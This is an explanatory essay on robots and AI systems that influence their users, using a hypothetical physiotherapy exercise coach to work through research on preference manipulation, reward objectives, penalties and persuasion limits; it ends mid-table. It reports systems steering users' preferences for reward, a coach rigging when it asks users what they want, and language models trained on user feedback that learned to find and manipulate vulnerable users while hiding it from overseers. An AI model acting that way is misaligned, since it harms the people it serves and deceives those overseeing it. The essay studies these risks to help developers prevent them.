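Keeping examples of such influence out of the training data may not prevent it. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software on recordings of people working together, without letting it experiment on anyone. The software could find ways of influencing people that did not appear in the recordings by combining pieces of behaviour that did. In their benign example, a robot helping someone cook might put a plate next to them to prompt them to serve the food.

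### A definition that leaves out the user's interest

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a new robot policy influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's original policy and the person behaves differently with it than they would at baseline. This is narrower than influence in general. A coach that nags its user into giving up exercise changes the user's behaviour, but it isn't influential in this sense because doing so lowers its reward.

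Neither condition mentions what the person wants. A robot arm that turns a cup so that someone takes it by the handle can meet both if this speeds up the handover, and so can a car that cuts people off. Sagheb and colleagues first describe influence as intentional change, but their formal definition doesn't require intention, so it would cover a coach that gradually came to give easy sessions without predicting their effect.

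Suppose the exercise coach's baseline is to suggest the hard session every evening, which earns 58.8 points. A new policy could keep suggesting hard sessions but also remind the user to put out their mat before dinner. If this raises the completion rate from 70% to 80%, it earns 84 × 0.8 = 67.2 points. Another policy could suggest only easy sessions, which earns 72.8 points once the user's preference shifts. Both new policies influence the user, and software that maximizes reward will choose the one that suggests only easy sessions.

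The result also depends on the baseline. If the maker compares its new coach with last year's model, which already suggested only easy sessions, the new coach gets no more reward than the old one and is classed as uninfluential. Sagheb and colleagues write that their definition allows designers to optimise for "positive influence on humans", but it requires only that the robot's reward improve.

### When people get used to the robot

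Planning around how a person will respond works less well once the person has learned what to expect. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in driving experiments, which the 2025 paper describes in full. A simulated car tried to slow people down on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, with 12 encounters in each setting. The car used the two-part calculation above and treated every encounter as new.

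The 45 online participants chose whether to yield to the car or pass it. By the end, they passed significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection, but at the roundabout they had rarely yielded in the first place. Ten other people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and they got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change.

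Sagheb and colleagues' framework extends the robot's plan to include this adaptation. It has four parts:

1. The person acts according to the visible situation and a hidden strategy, *z*, such as driving aggressively or defensively.
2. The strategy changes in response to the robot, following rules that the framework calls φ. One rule might be to slow down whenever the robot merges.
3. The rules can change too. After several merges, the driver may start to speed up instead.
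4. The robot cannot observe *z* or φ, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates these after every human action. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting their effects on *z* and φ.

For the exercise coach, *z* could be the session the user currently wants, and φ the number of easy evenings in a row it takes to change that. Suppose the coach starts by assigning equal probability to the user wanting the easy or the hard session, then suggests the easy one, and the user completes it. A user who wants the easy session completes it 90% of the time, and one who wants the hard session 50% of the time, so the probability that the user wants the easy session rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. To learn φ, the coach would have to observe how the user's wishes change after different runs of suggestions. A planner could choose such runs just to learn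 what changes this user's wishes.

The calculation is often too large to solve exactly, so in a drone experiment Sagheb and colleagues used a simplified version that looks one update ahead and adds a reward for keeping the person uncertain about the drone's goal. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was very close.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met the unpredictable drone 25 times and a drone using the older method 25 times. The drone backed up when a person insisted on going first, so the experiment measured how long it spent in reverse. The drone using the older method spent significantly more time reversing. Its reversing time also rose between the first eight encounters and the last eight, but not significantly, so this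 experiment provides weaker evidence than the driving experiments that people adapt.

The second experiment tested a nearly exact solution of the framework with 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove alongside three versions of a car, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection per version. One version used the older method, one used that method with random noise added to its movements, and one used the new framework. The researchers measured how far people got, how many collisions occurred and how much reward the car earned.

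All three cars could slow people down at first, but only the new one kept doing so; adding noise was not enough to preserve the robot's influence. People made less progress with the new car in both settings, and it earned more reward. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy car on the highway. People found it the hardest of the three to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it.

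These results measure success for the robot. The car was rewarded when the participant slowed down, even though participants scored points for making progress. A collision took only 10 points off the car's reward, but its model of the person assumed a loss of 100, so the model predicted that people would give way to avoid a crash. Sagheb and colleagues say the framework guided people to drive more defensively, which may be desirable on a real road. In the experiment, people could no longer learn to counter the robot's influence. A hip patient who notices that the coach always recommends what scores well can start to ignore it, and a planner that accounts for this adaptation could take away that protection.

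### Coordination, courtesy and trust

The case for this kind of planning is that ignoring people's reactions also has drawbacks. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) say that treating other drivers as moving obstacles is physically safe but makes cars defensive and hard for others to interpret. Their car was more efficient when it took drivers' responses into account. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh adds that the resulting behaviour is safer in many settings, and that the benefits could extend to whole road networks. In traffic simulations, average delays were four times lower when self-driving cars' routes helped to reduce congestion. That figure compares the best arrangement with the worst one produced by selfish routing, so a typical gain would be smaller.

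A robot that always gives way may be unable to do its job. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove alongside a simulated car that was trying to merge, 20 times for each of three versions of the car. People took advantage of the predictable, yielding version more and more. An unpredictable version kept getting them to yield. The third version switched to unpredictable behaviour when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded, or when the software estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

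The switching version held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one. But people's median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what this cost:

| Car's behaviour | Trusted it to behave safely | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and yielding | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Mun and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the switching car significantly more than the unpredictable one, but its median rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale. The ratings also don't show whether people disliked the unpredictability or having to give way. A predictable but assertive car might have separated the two, but the researchers tried one only in simulation, where it lost its influence, as the yielding car did. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain,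 which largely determined the result.

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) point out that better models of people had made autonomous cars more aggressive, because the software was getting better at pursuing a selfish objective. They propose penalising the car for any extra inconvenience it causes the other driver, compared with an alternative. In simulation, a car with a larger penalty left more room when it merged, or waited and merged behind the other driver.

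The researchers tried three alternatives: the robot car is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. When a driver wanted to turn right in front of the robot car, the first two alternatives led the car to slow down and let the driver go. With the third, the car went first, because carrying on as before already meant making the driver wait.

The choice of alternative matters just as much for the exercise coach. Comparing the coach with having no robot gives no penalty, because a user steered to easy sessions still recovers more than they would without one. Comparing it with a coach that suggests only hard sessions gives a large penalty, because the user would recover more with that coach. If the coach has already been suggesting easy sessions for a month, comparing it with carrying on as before also gives no penalty.

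The case for planned influence is weaker for a coach than for a car. Two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, so one has to give way, and a car that always yields may never merge. A patient and a coach have no such conflict. If the patient learns that complaining of tiredness gets them an easy session, that is mostly their own business. A coach still needs to predict how its user will respond, if only to warn them that a week of easy sessions may change what they want. But it has little need to be unpredictable, and a coach built like the drone would be rewarded for keeping patients from working out why it makes its suggestions, so no design team could have it explain its reasons to them beforehand.

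### What to look for in the software

A developer can start by writing down the robot's reward and the user's reward separately and looking for outcomes that raise one and lower the other. The exercise coach earns a full point when the user completes an easy session and rates it well, but that session does only half as much for recovery as a hard one. If the developer has only one reward function, labelled "user satisfaction", they should check whether it represents what the user wants or just what the maker can measure.

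Next, the developer should find out whether the software's prediction of the user depends on what the robot does. Such a prediction may come from an explicit model, as in Sadigh and colleagues' car, or from a learned summary of past encounters, as in the air hockey robot. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot also has such a model, but it steers people in order to learn their goals, so finding one doesn't prove that the robot exploits anyone. A robot without one isn't necessarily safe either, because software can learn by trial and error that some actions work without representing why.

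The third thing to check is repeated contact, which gives the software more opportunity to influence a user if it remembers them between sessions and counts reward from later ones. The coach has 84 evenings, far more encounters than people had with any one robot in these experiments.

When all three are present, the developer can run the planner with different planning horizons, much as Xie and colleagues compared their two versions. Over *n* evenings, suggesting hard sessions earns 0.7*n* points, and suggesting easy ones earns 3.5 + 0.9(*n* − 7) if *n* is at least 7. The totals are equal at 14 evenings. If, for the same user on the same day, the coach recommends the hard session with a ten-evening horizon and the easy one with a twenty-evening horizon, the difference comes from its prediction of how the user will change.

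The developer should also check for rules, such as the switching car's 60% threshold, that make the robot push harder when people stop complying. A coach with a similar rule would put the most pressure on patients who had begun to resist, including those whose hip hurt.

In a generative social robot, the prediction may be inside the language model, where a developer cannot easily isolate it or change how far ahead it extends. As a rough substitute, the developer can give the model the same request with and without the user's history, and then with and without the maker's sales or engagement targets. If the advice about tonight's exercise changes when only the targets change, the robot is using information about the user for the maker's purposes.

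## Choosing an objective that does not reward changing the user

The exercise coach can score higher by changing what its user wants, because its objective scores each evening by the user's preferences that evening. A developer who discovers this could keep the planning software and change the objective. But the user's preferences may differ between the start and the end of the programme, and a policy that rates well by the initial preferences may rate badly by the later ones, or the reverse. Any objective must favour one set or combine them, even if nobody on the team has considered the choice.

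### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually model a robot's task as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible situations, called states, and the robot's possible actions. It also includes the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step and stays the same throughout.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) replaces the single reward function with a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to the robot taking action *a* in state *s* and producing state *s*′. The robot's actions can change θ as well as the state of the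 world.

People can also evaluate evenings they would spend in a different frame of mind. On the first day, the hip patient might dislike the idea of a month of easy sessions, even knowing they would come to enjoy them. The developer therefore has to choose which reward function to apply to each evening before summing the rewards.

A simplified version of the coach shows how much the choice of objective matters. The programme lasts 30 evenings, and instead of the maker's points, the numbers now represent how much the user values an evening. Steering the user to the easy session on even one evening permanently changes their preferences, while hard sessions and silence leave them unchanged.

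| | Hard session | Easy session | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Changed user | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The user would like 30 hard sessions best before their preferences change, but 30 easy ones best afterward. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have.

Influence is defined relative to an inaction policy, under which the robot always does nothing. The inaction baseline is how the person's cognitive state, θ, would develop under that policy. A policy influences the person if it makes some sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

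This definition includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly. The system's behaviour does not depend on the person, but if random behaviour happens to change people, the objective still has an influence incentive.

Inaction is hard to define for a home robot. It could mean that the coach stays silent, is switched off, or was never bought by the patient. Even a silent robot in the living room may remind someone to exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is sometimes unclear and recommend extra caution about influence in those cases.

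### Eight ways to score thirty evenings

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last, ParetoUD, combines a condition they call unambiguous desirability with the economists' idea of Pareto efficiency.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Best policy for the coach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening by the user's preferences that evening | Steer to easy (265 against 180) | Rewards making people easier to please |
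| Final reward | Every evening by the preferences the user ends up with | Steer to easy (270 against 180) | Ignores what the user wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Every evening by first-day preferences | All hard (180 against 120) | Ignores later changes of mind, and can still reward changing people |
| Natural shifts reward | Each evening by the preferences the user would have had by then without the robot | All hard (180 against 120) | Gives no credit for welcome changes that need the robot's help |
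| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but allows only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the robot | All hard (180) | Forbids welcome changes, and may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Tonight only, by tonight's preferences | Hard (6 against 4) | Misses delayed harm and cannot plan a recovery |
| Privileged reward | Every evening by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Hard or easy, depending on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
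| ParetoUD | Accepts a policy only if every version of the user likes it at least as much as inaction, and no other accepted policy is better for one version and as good for the rest | At least five easy evenings, the rest hard | Often allows only inaction |

Thirty hard sessions are worth 30 × 6 = 180 by real-time reward, first-day preferences or final preferences, because a user who does only hard sessions never changes. Steering the user with 30 easy sessions is worth 4 on the first evening and 9 on each of the other 29 by real-time reward, for a total of 265. By first-day preferences, the easy sessions are worth only 30 × 4 = 120. By final preferences, they are worth 30 × 9 = 270, because the changed user values even the first evening at 9.

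Developers may have chosen one of these objectives without realising it. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses something close to real-time reward, since people click on what they want at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings can resemble final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it and the answer may have swayed them. For a robot coach, a rating after each session leads to real-time reward, a satisfaction survey in the last week leads to final reward, and a questionnaire completed before the user first uses the robot leads to initial reward.

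Real-time reward also assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale. In one of the paper's examples, a person at first values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person values them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but a system that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last, because influencing the changed person scores 20 and leaving the original person alone scores only 5. A coach could make the same mistake if its users simply became more generous with their ratings.

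Carroll and colleagues show that initial reward can still give a system a reason to change the user, using a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but becoming a poet would change his preferences and he would dislike the life. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he would give each step a value of −10. A hip patient whose first-day ambition was to run a marathon could end up in a similar position.

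A robot that maximises initial reward can also keep acting on preferences the user has good reason to drop. Suppose the user has a fall after ten hard sessions, for reasons unrelated to the robot, and now values hard sessions at 2 and easy ones at 9. A coach that uses first-day preferences keeps suggesting hard sessions. By the user's preferences at the time of each session, the programme is worth (10 × 6) + (20 × 2) = 100. Switching to easy sessions after the fall would have made it worth (10 × 6) + (20 × 9) = 240.

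The natural shifts reward handles the fall correctly, because the user would have changed without the robot. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also gives a coach no reason to help someone acquire a taste for exercise they would never have developed alone, and the constrained objective forbids the coach from doing so. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under the constrained objective is to do nothing.

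ParetoUD allows influence only if every version of the person prefers the result to inaction. If the coach stays silent on all 30 evenings, both versions of the user value the outcome at 90.

| Policy | Value to the original user | Value to the changed user | At least as good as silence for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hard sessions | 180 | 60 | No |
| 30 easy sessions | 120 | 270 | Yes |
| 25 hard, 5 easy | 170 | 95 | Yes |
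| 26 hard, 4 easy | 172 | 88 | No |

ParetoUD therefore rejects the original user's favorite policy on behalf of a changed user who would never exist under that policy. It considers the changed user because the coach could cause that change. It accepts 30 easy sessions, although they change the user on the first evening, because even the original user prefers them to silence. The acceptable mixtures also change the user, since they all include easy sessions.

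Carroll and colleagues see excessive caution as the main weakness of ParetoUD. The coach would have this problem if the user valued a silent evening at 6, the same as a hard session. Easy sessions would then be worse than silence for the original user, and hard ones worse for the changed user, so ParetoUD would allow only silence. If the user valued silence at 3, ParetoUD would instead be too permissive, because a manipulative coach can still be better than no robot.

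There may be no formula that works in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, the values become 100 and −100, so real-time reward favours converting him whenever the horizon is three steps or more. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out, but if it does, she will be energised and want more nudges.

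Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. Better measurement wouldn't solve this, because in this model the developer already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person.

The developer therefore has to use facts that are not in the model. The hip patient asked for hard sessions before the robot had any influence, and a physiotherapist prescribed them. These are good reasons to use this patient's first-day preferences, at least until something other than the robot changes the patient's mind. The case for using first-day preferences would be weaker for a patient who was depressed after surgery and wanted no exercise on the first day.

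### Why changing the planning horizon is not enough

Real-time reward favours steering only if the coach's software plans beyond the current evening. Over *n* evenings, hard sessions are worth 6*n*, while steering is worth 4 on the first evening and 9 on each later one, or 9*n* − 5 in total. The software therefore selects the hard session by 6 to 4 when its horizon is one evening, but steering by 13 to 12 when its horizon is two.

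A short horizon can prevent influence in two ways. First, a system that trains over ten evenings cannot learn a strategy for influencing the user that needs twenty. Second, some influence is possible within the horizon but lowers reward at first, and the horizon ends before later reward can make up for the loss.

Carroll and colleagues proved a general result about the second kind for a person who can change only once, cannot change back, and whose response to each action is certain. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. The 30-evening coach meets this condition, because easy sessions are worth 9 an evening after the change and hard ones are worth 6 before it.

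The 84-evening version of the coach follows the same pattern. Steering increases the coach's reward whenever the horizon is more than twice as long as the change takes, so even a user who takes a month to change is worth steering if the software plans far enough ahead.

But short horizons can also create incentives to influence users. The paper's example is clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and a system that counts only the next click doesn't account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

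A coach could do something similar by offering a quiz instead of exercise. Suppose the user values the quiz at 7, but it bores them so much that they value every later suggestion from the robot at 2. With a horizon of one evening, the coach offers the quiz, because a hard session is worth only 6. With a horizon of two evenings, it doesn't offer the quiz on the first, because 7 + 2 is less than the 12 that two hard sessions are worth. But steering is worth 13 over the same two evenings, which is more than either.

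A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of the quiz might therefore bring back the steering. There may be no single horizon beyond which influence is always worthwhile. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence becomes possible with a horizon of two steps but is worthwhile only with horizons of six to fifteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always choosing the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that this seemingly short-sighted recommender will end up with the best long-term policy if its makers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions become accurate enough. Similarly, a coach that chose tonight's session by predicting how many sessions the user would complete by week twelve would have a twelve-week horizon,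 even if it made only one choice at a time.

A coach that considers only tonight's outcome would also do its job badly. Hard sessions benefit the hip patient months later, so the coach would have no reason to suggest one if the patient finds it unpleasant.

### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

Another option is to keep the long horizon and stop the software from counting any reward it gets by changing preferences. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive. The software plans as if its actions had no effect on certain things about the person, even though they do.

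*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method for this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Preferences are a clear example, since few developers would want to specify which preferences their users should have.

The method starts from a diagram of causes and effects. The coach's suggestion affects tonight's session, which has a value to the user. The suggestion also affects the user's preferences, which determine the value of later sessions. In a diagram with a single decision, the software has an incentive to control preferences only if a path of arrows leads from its action through preferences to reward. A path-specific objective removes that path in four steps:

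1. Choose a default behaviour for the robot, such as silence.
2. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop under the default.
3. Work out what each possible action would lead to, but with preferences fixed at those estimates.
4. Choose the action with the highest total reward.

For the 30-evening coach, preferences under silence stay at 6 for hard sessions and 4 for easy ones, so steering is worth 120 and hard sessions are worth 180, the same values as under the natural shifts reward. The coach can still plan a whole month of recovery, because the method removes only the benefit of changing the user.

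Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short one gives 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

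The same thing happens if the agent pushes the person in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it could be a problem for a coach. Suppose the coach tries one easy session as an experiment, and the user comes to prefer them. If the software then fixes preferences at their current values, it will suggest easy sessions for the rest of the month, exploiting a change it had no incentive to cause. Fixing preferences at their first-day values would prevent this, but the software would then also ignore changes like the one after the fall.

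The method is safe only if preferences are also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They tested this in a simulation where software recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. None of them stopped the drift completely, and even random recommendations caused some.

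The hip patient may not be stable either. In the example, one easy evening is enough to change the user, and a coach might have a good reason to suggest one, such as a swollen hip.

The estimates are also difficult to check, because beyond a single step, the effects that the method needs cannot be measured by experiments alone. Measuring them directly would require observing a patient who had done a month of easy sessions but still had the preferences of someone who had done none. Developers therefore have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how preferences develop.

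### Penalising changes in preference

A developer can subtract a penalty for changing people from the system's objective, instead of hiding the benefit of changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the changes before releasing a system. Its software is trained on records of past recommendations and choices to predict how a user's preferences will develop. It then simulates the same users with a new recommender.

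They compare the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes they have some reason to trust. The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is how preferences would develop under random recommendations, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

The distance between a policy's effects and a safe shift is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the policy produced, minus their value under the safe preferences. For the coach, steering is worth 265 under the preferences it produces and 120 under the safe preferences, which here are those of the first day, so its distance is 145. Hard sessions have a distance of zero.

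The training objective adds up the value of the recommendations as measured by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. If natural preferences are those the user would have with a silent robot, steering scores 265 + 120 + 120 = 505 and hard sessions score 180 + 180 + 180 = 540, so the penalty on steering is just large enough. Steering would score higher if the initial and natural values each counted for less than about 0.71 as much as the current one.

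The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the maker copied the recommender study and defined natural preferences as those of a user whose coach picks sessions at random. That user would have a 75% chance of changing within two evenings. By those preferences, 30 easy sessions are worth about 260 and 30 hard ones about 68, so steering would score 645 and hard sessions 428. The penalty would then favour the change it was meant to prevent. Although random recommendations may be a fair substitute for having no recommender, random exercise sessions don't show what a user would prefer without a coach.

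Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. "Long horizon" here means the recommender learned to maximise the total over ten steps.

| Value of recommendations | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
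| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences into one narrow region, and its recommendations came to have slightly negative value when measured by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the value measured by current preferences fell by about 30%, which a company might not accept. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained the penalised recommender to maximise it.

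A real developer would not know users' true preferences and would have to rely on the learned predictions. The predictions ranked the recommenders correctly but made the bad ones look better than they were. For a recommender trained on simulated choices without a penalty, the predicted sum was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36. A developer could use such estimates to choose between two versions of a coach, but not to show that either was safe.

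The experiment also assumed a formula for how users choose between items. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people. They trained their predictive model on thousands of user histories from a mixture of recommenders. A company that had sold only one version of its coach would have no comparable data.

Another problem with penalties and path-specific objectives, according to Ashton and Franklin, is that they don't account for meta-preferences, so neither distinguishes changes the user welcomes from changes they would resent. A coach with a strong enough penalty would do nothing for a patient who wishes they liked exercise, and Ashton and Franklin also consider it harmful to trap people in preferences they don't want. Exempting changes the user has asked for would help only if the robot had not influenced the request.

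### Learning an objective while pursuing it

All these methods need some record of what the user wants, and a robot may still be collecting that record when it starts work. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may deliberately push its learning in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" facts it already knows. It may also choose actions that are worse by every reward function it is considering.

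Suppose the coach asks its user once which session they prefer, then follows that answer for the rest of the programme. It expects a reward of 9 per evening if the answer is "easy" and 6 if it is "hard". The user says "easy" 30% of the time in the morning and 80% late in the evening. Asking in the morning therefore gives an expected reward of (0.3 × 9) + (0.7 × 6) = 6.9 per evening, while asking late in the evening gives (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 6) = 8.4. The coach waits to ask until the user is tired, and once the user has said "easy", it has a reason never to ask again.

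Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that an agent's learning process should have. Unriggability means that the agent cannot steer its learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. A coach that can choose when to ask, as in the example, lacks this property. Uninfluenceability means that the agent learns its reward function by finding out facts about its environment. The coach could learn from what the user told the physiotherapist before the robot arrived, because it can discover this but can't alter it. The user's wishes in week six don't qualify, since the coach may have changed them.

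These properties keep the robot from tampering with its own objective, but they don't protect the user in the same way. Derek's assistant could learn his ambition perfectly from an old diary and still push him into a life he disliked. The properties also work best when the user already has a settled preference for the robot to learn, and a patient who has never done rehabilitation exercises may not have one on the first day.

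### Influence that trained systems have found

An incentive to influence users does harm only if a system learns to act on it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward was feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up button in many chat programs, in situations resembling ordinary use.

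The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Williams and Carroll found that further safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

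The 2% figure is worrying for a coach. The 84-evening coach had to steer every user for a week to find out whom it could change, so trying this increased its expected reward only if more than one user in eleven was susceptible. A language model that can recognise susceptible people from what they say can leave everyone else alone, and so gives up almost no reward on them. Its maker would then see good average ratings and normal conversations. If 2% of patients were vulnerable, a trial with 30 patients would have a 55% chance of including none of them.

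The experiment shows that a system can learn during training to identify the few users it can manipulate for higher reward, without anyone programming it to look for them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real patients would respond to manipulation or how much it would change what they want. Language models have become much more capable since 2024, which does not remove the incentive to manipulate and may make vulnerable people easier to recognise.

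A company that trained a generative coach on its users' nightly ratings would create much the same conditions in people's homes. It could still read the ratings to find faults, such as a voice that is too quiet or confusing instructions, without using them as a training reward.

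## Limiting persuasion and giving the user control

Removing users' ratings from the training reward gives a generative coach less incentive to manipulate people. The coach is still meant to influence its user every evening, so its developers have to decide how far it may go. Andriella and colleagues organise such decisions in a framework based on earlier research and three workshops, which included debates among sixteen experts from fields such as robotics, psychology, philosophy and law.

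The framework covers six phases, from a robot's design to its retirement. In each phase, designers look for five risks: loss of autonomy, biased models of the user, dehumanisation, manipulation and violations of privacy. Andriella and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hypothetical robot that gives cognitive training to older adults with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in mental abilities beyond that of normal ageing. They do not test whether robots designed this way manipulate people less.

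### Whether to personalise at all

A robot can suit its user without learning anything about them. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, where the user chooses the settings, from adaptation, where the robot responds to the situation, for example by lowering its voice in a quiet room. In personalisation, the robot builds a model of one person and changes its behaviour to match. Customisation is easier to understand and control, but it takes effort and can be hard for people who are not confident with technology.

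In the cognitive-training example, personalisation is justified because users differ in ability, tiredness and motivation. But the robot personalises only the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement, and it collects no data unrelated to these.

Style of encouragement is the riskiest of the three. A robot can tell whether an exercise was too hard from how well the person did it, but it judges encouragement mainly by whether the person complied. A robot that personalises encouragement is therefore learning how to persuade that person. Designers can reduce the risk by letting it choose only among a few kinds of encouragement that a therapist would be happy to use with anyone.

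The exercise coach needs only limited personalisation, because the physiotherapist has already prescribed the exercises and the user can set the time of the reminder. The coach may still need to learn how the user's hip responds to each session, but it does not need to learn which tone of voice gets a tired user to exercise. The maker could test whether personalisation helps by comparing the personalised coach with one that the user sets up by hand. Without that comparison, the maker might credit personalisation with a benefit that comes from novelty or from having a robot in the room.

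Some people will not want the robot at all. Andriella and colleagues note that some older adults find robot companions infantilising and undignified, so developers cannot assume that someone who is lonely or needs care would benefit from one.

### Which techniques to allow

*Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception in Socially Assistive Robots* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) examines what a robot coach loses by being more open about what it is. It starts from an experiment in which 92 people exercised with the humanoid robot Pepper for as long as they liked. One version of Pepper claimed to be pleased to meet them and excited to work with them, and another claimed to share their opinions about exercise. People did significantly more repetitions with either version than with a neutral one that talked for just as long.

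Only three of the 52 people who met one of these two versions found its behaviour unacceptable. Many said that a robot obviously has no feelings, so it had not deceived them. Some participants were more bothered that Pepper seemed to be watching them exercise when it wasn't. One participant called Pepper's friendliness deceptive because it never pointed out mistakes.

Winkle and colleagues then wrote a franker version of the dialogue, in which Pepper mentioned that people had built and programmed it. It referred to other patients' difficulties instead of claiming to empathise, and suggested that the therapist would be impressed instead of claiming to be impressed itself. In an online study, 121 people watched videos of an actor exercising with each of three versions and rated them out of 5.

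| Average rating | No social talk | Franker social talk | Emotional social talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Goodwill | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.90 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Likeability | 3.31 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

The franker robot kept about four fifths of the gain in goodwill and likeability, and nearly all of the gain in expertise and trustworthiness. This suggests that a robot can be warm without pretending to have feelings. However, 67 of 120 people thought the emotional robot was the most motivating, compared with 41 who chose the franker one. Nobody exercised in this study, so it can't show how much less people would exercise with a franker coach.

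Winkle and colleagues recommend letting each user choose how humanlike the robot should be. A robot that doesn't pretend to have feelings is the better default, because a user who wants more warmth can ask for it, but one who is being swayed by pretended feelings may not think to turn them off. Andriella and colleagues would restrict emotional appeals unless users or "key stakeholders" explicitly allow them. Letting stakeholders decide is too permissive when the user is a competent adult, since a relative or a clinic could approve emotional pressure on someone who never agreed to it.

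The same reasoning can be applied to other techniques the coach might use:

| Technique | For | Against | Limit for the exercise coach |
|---|---|---|---|
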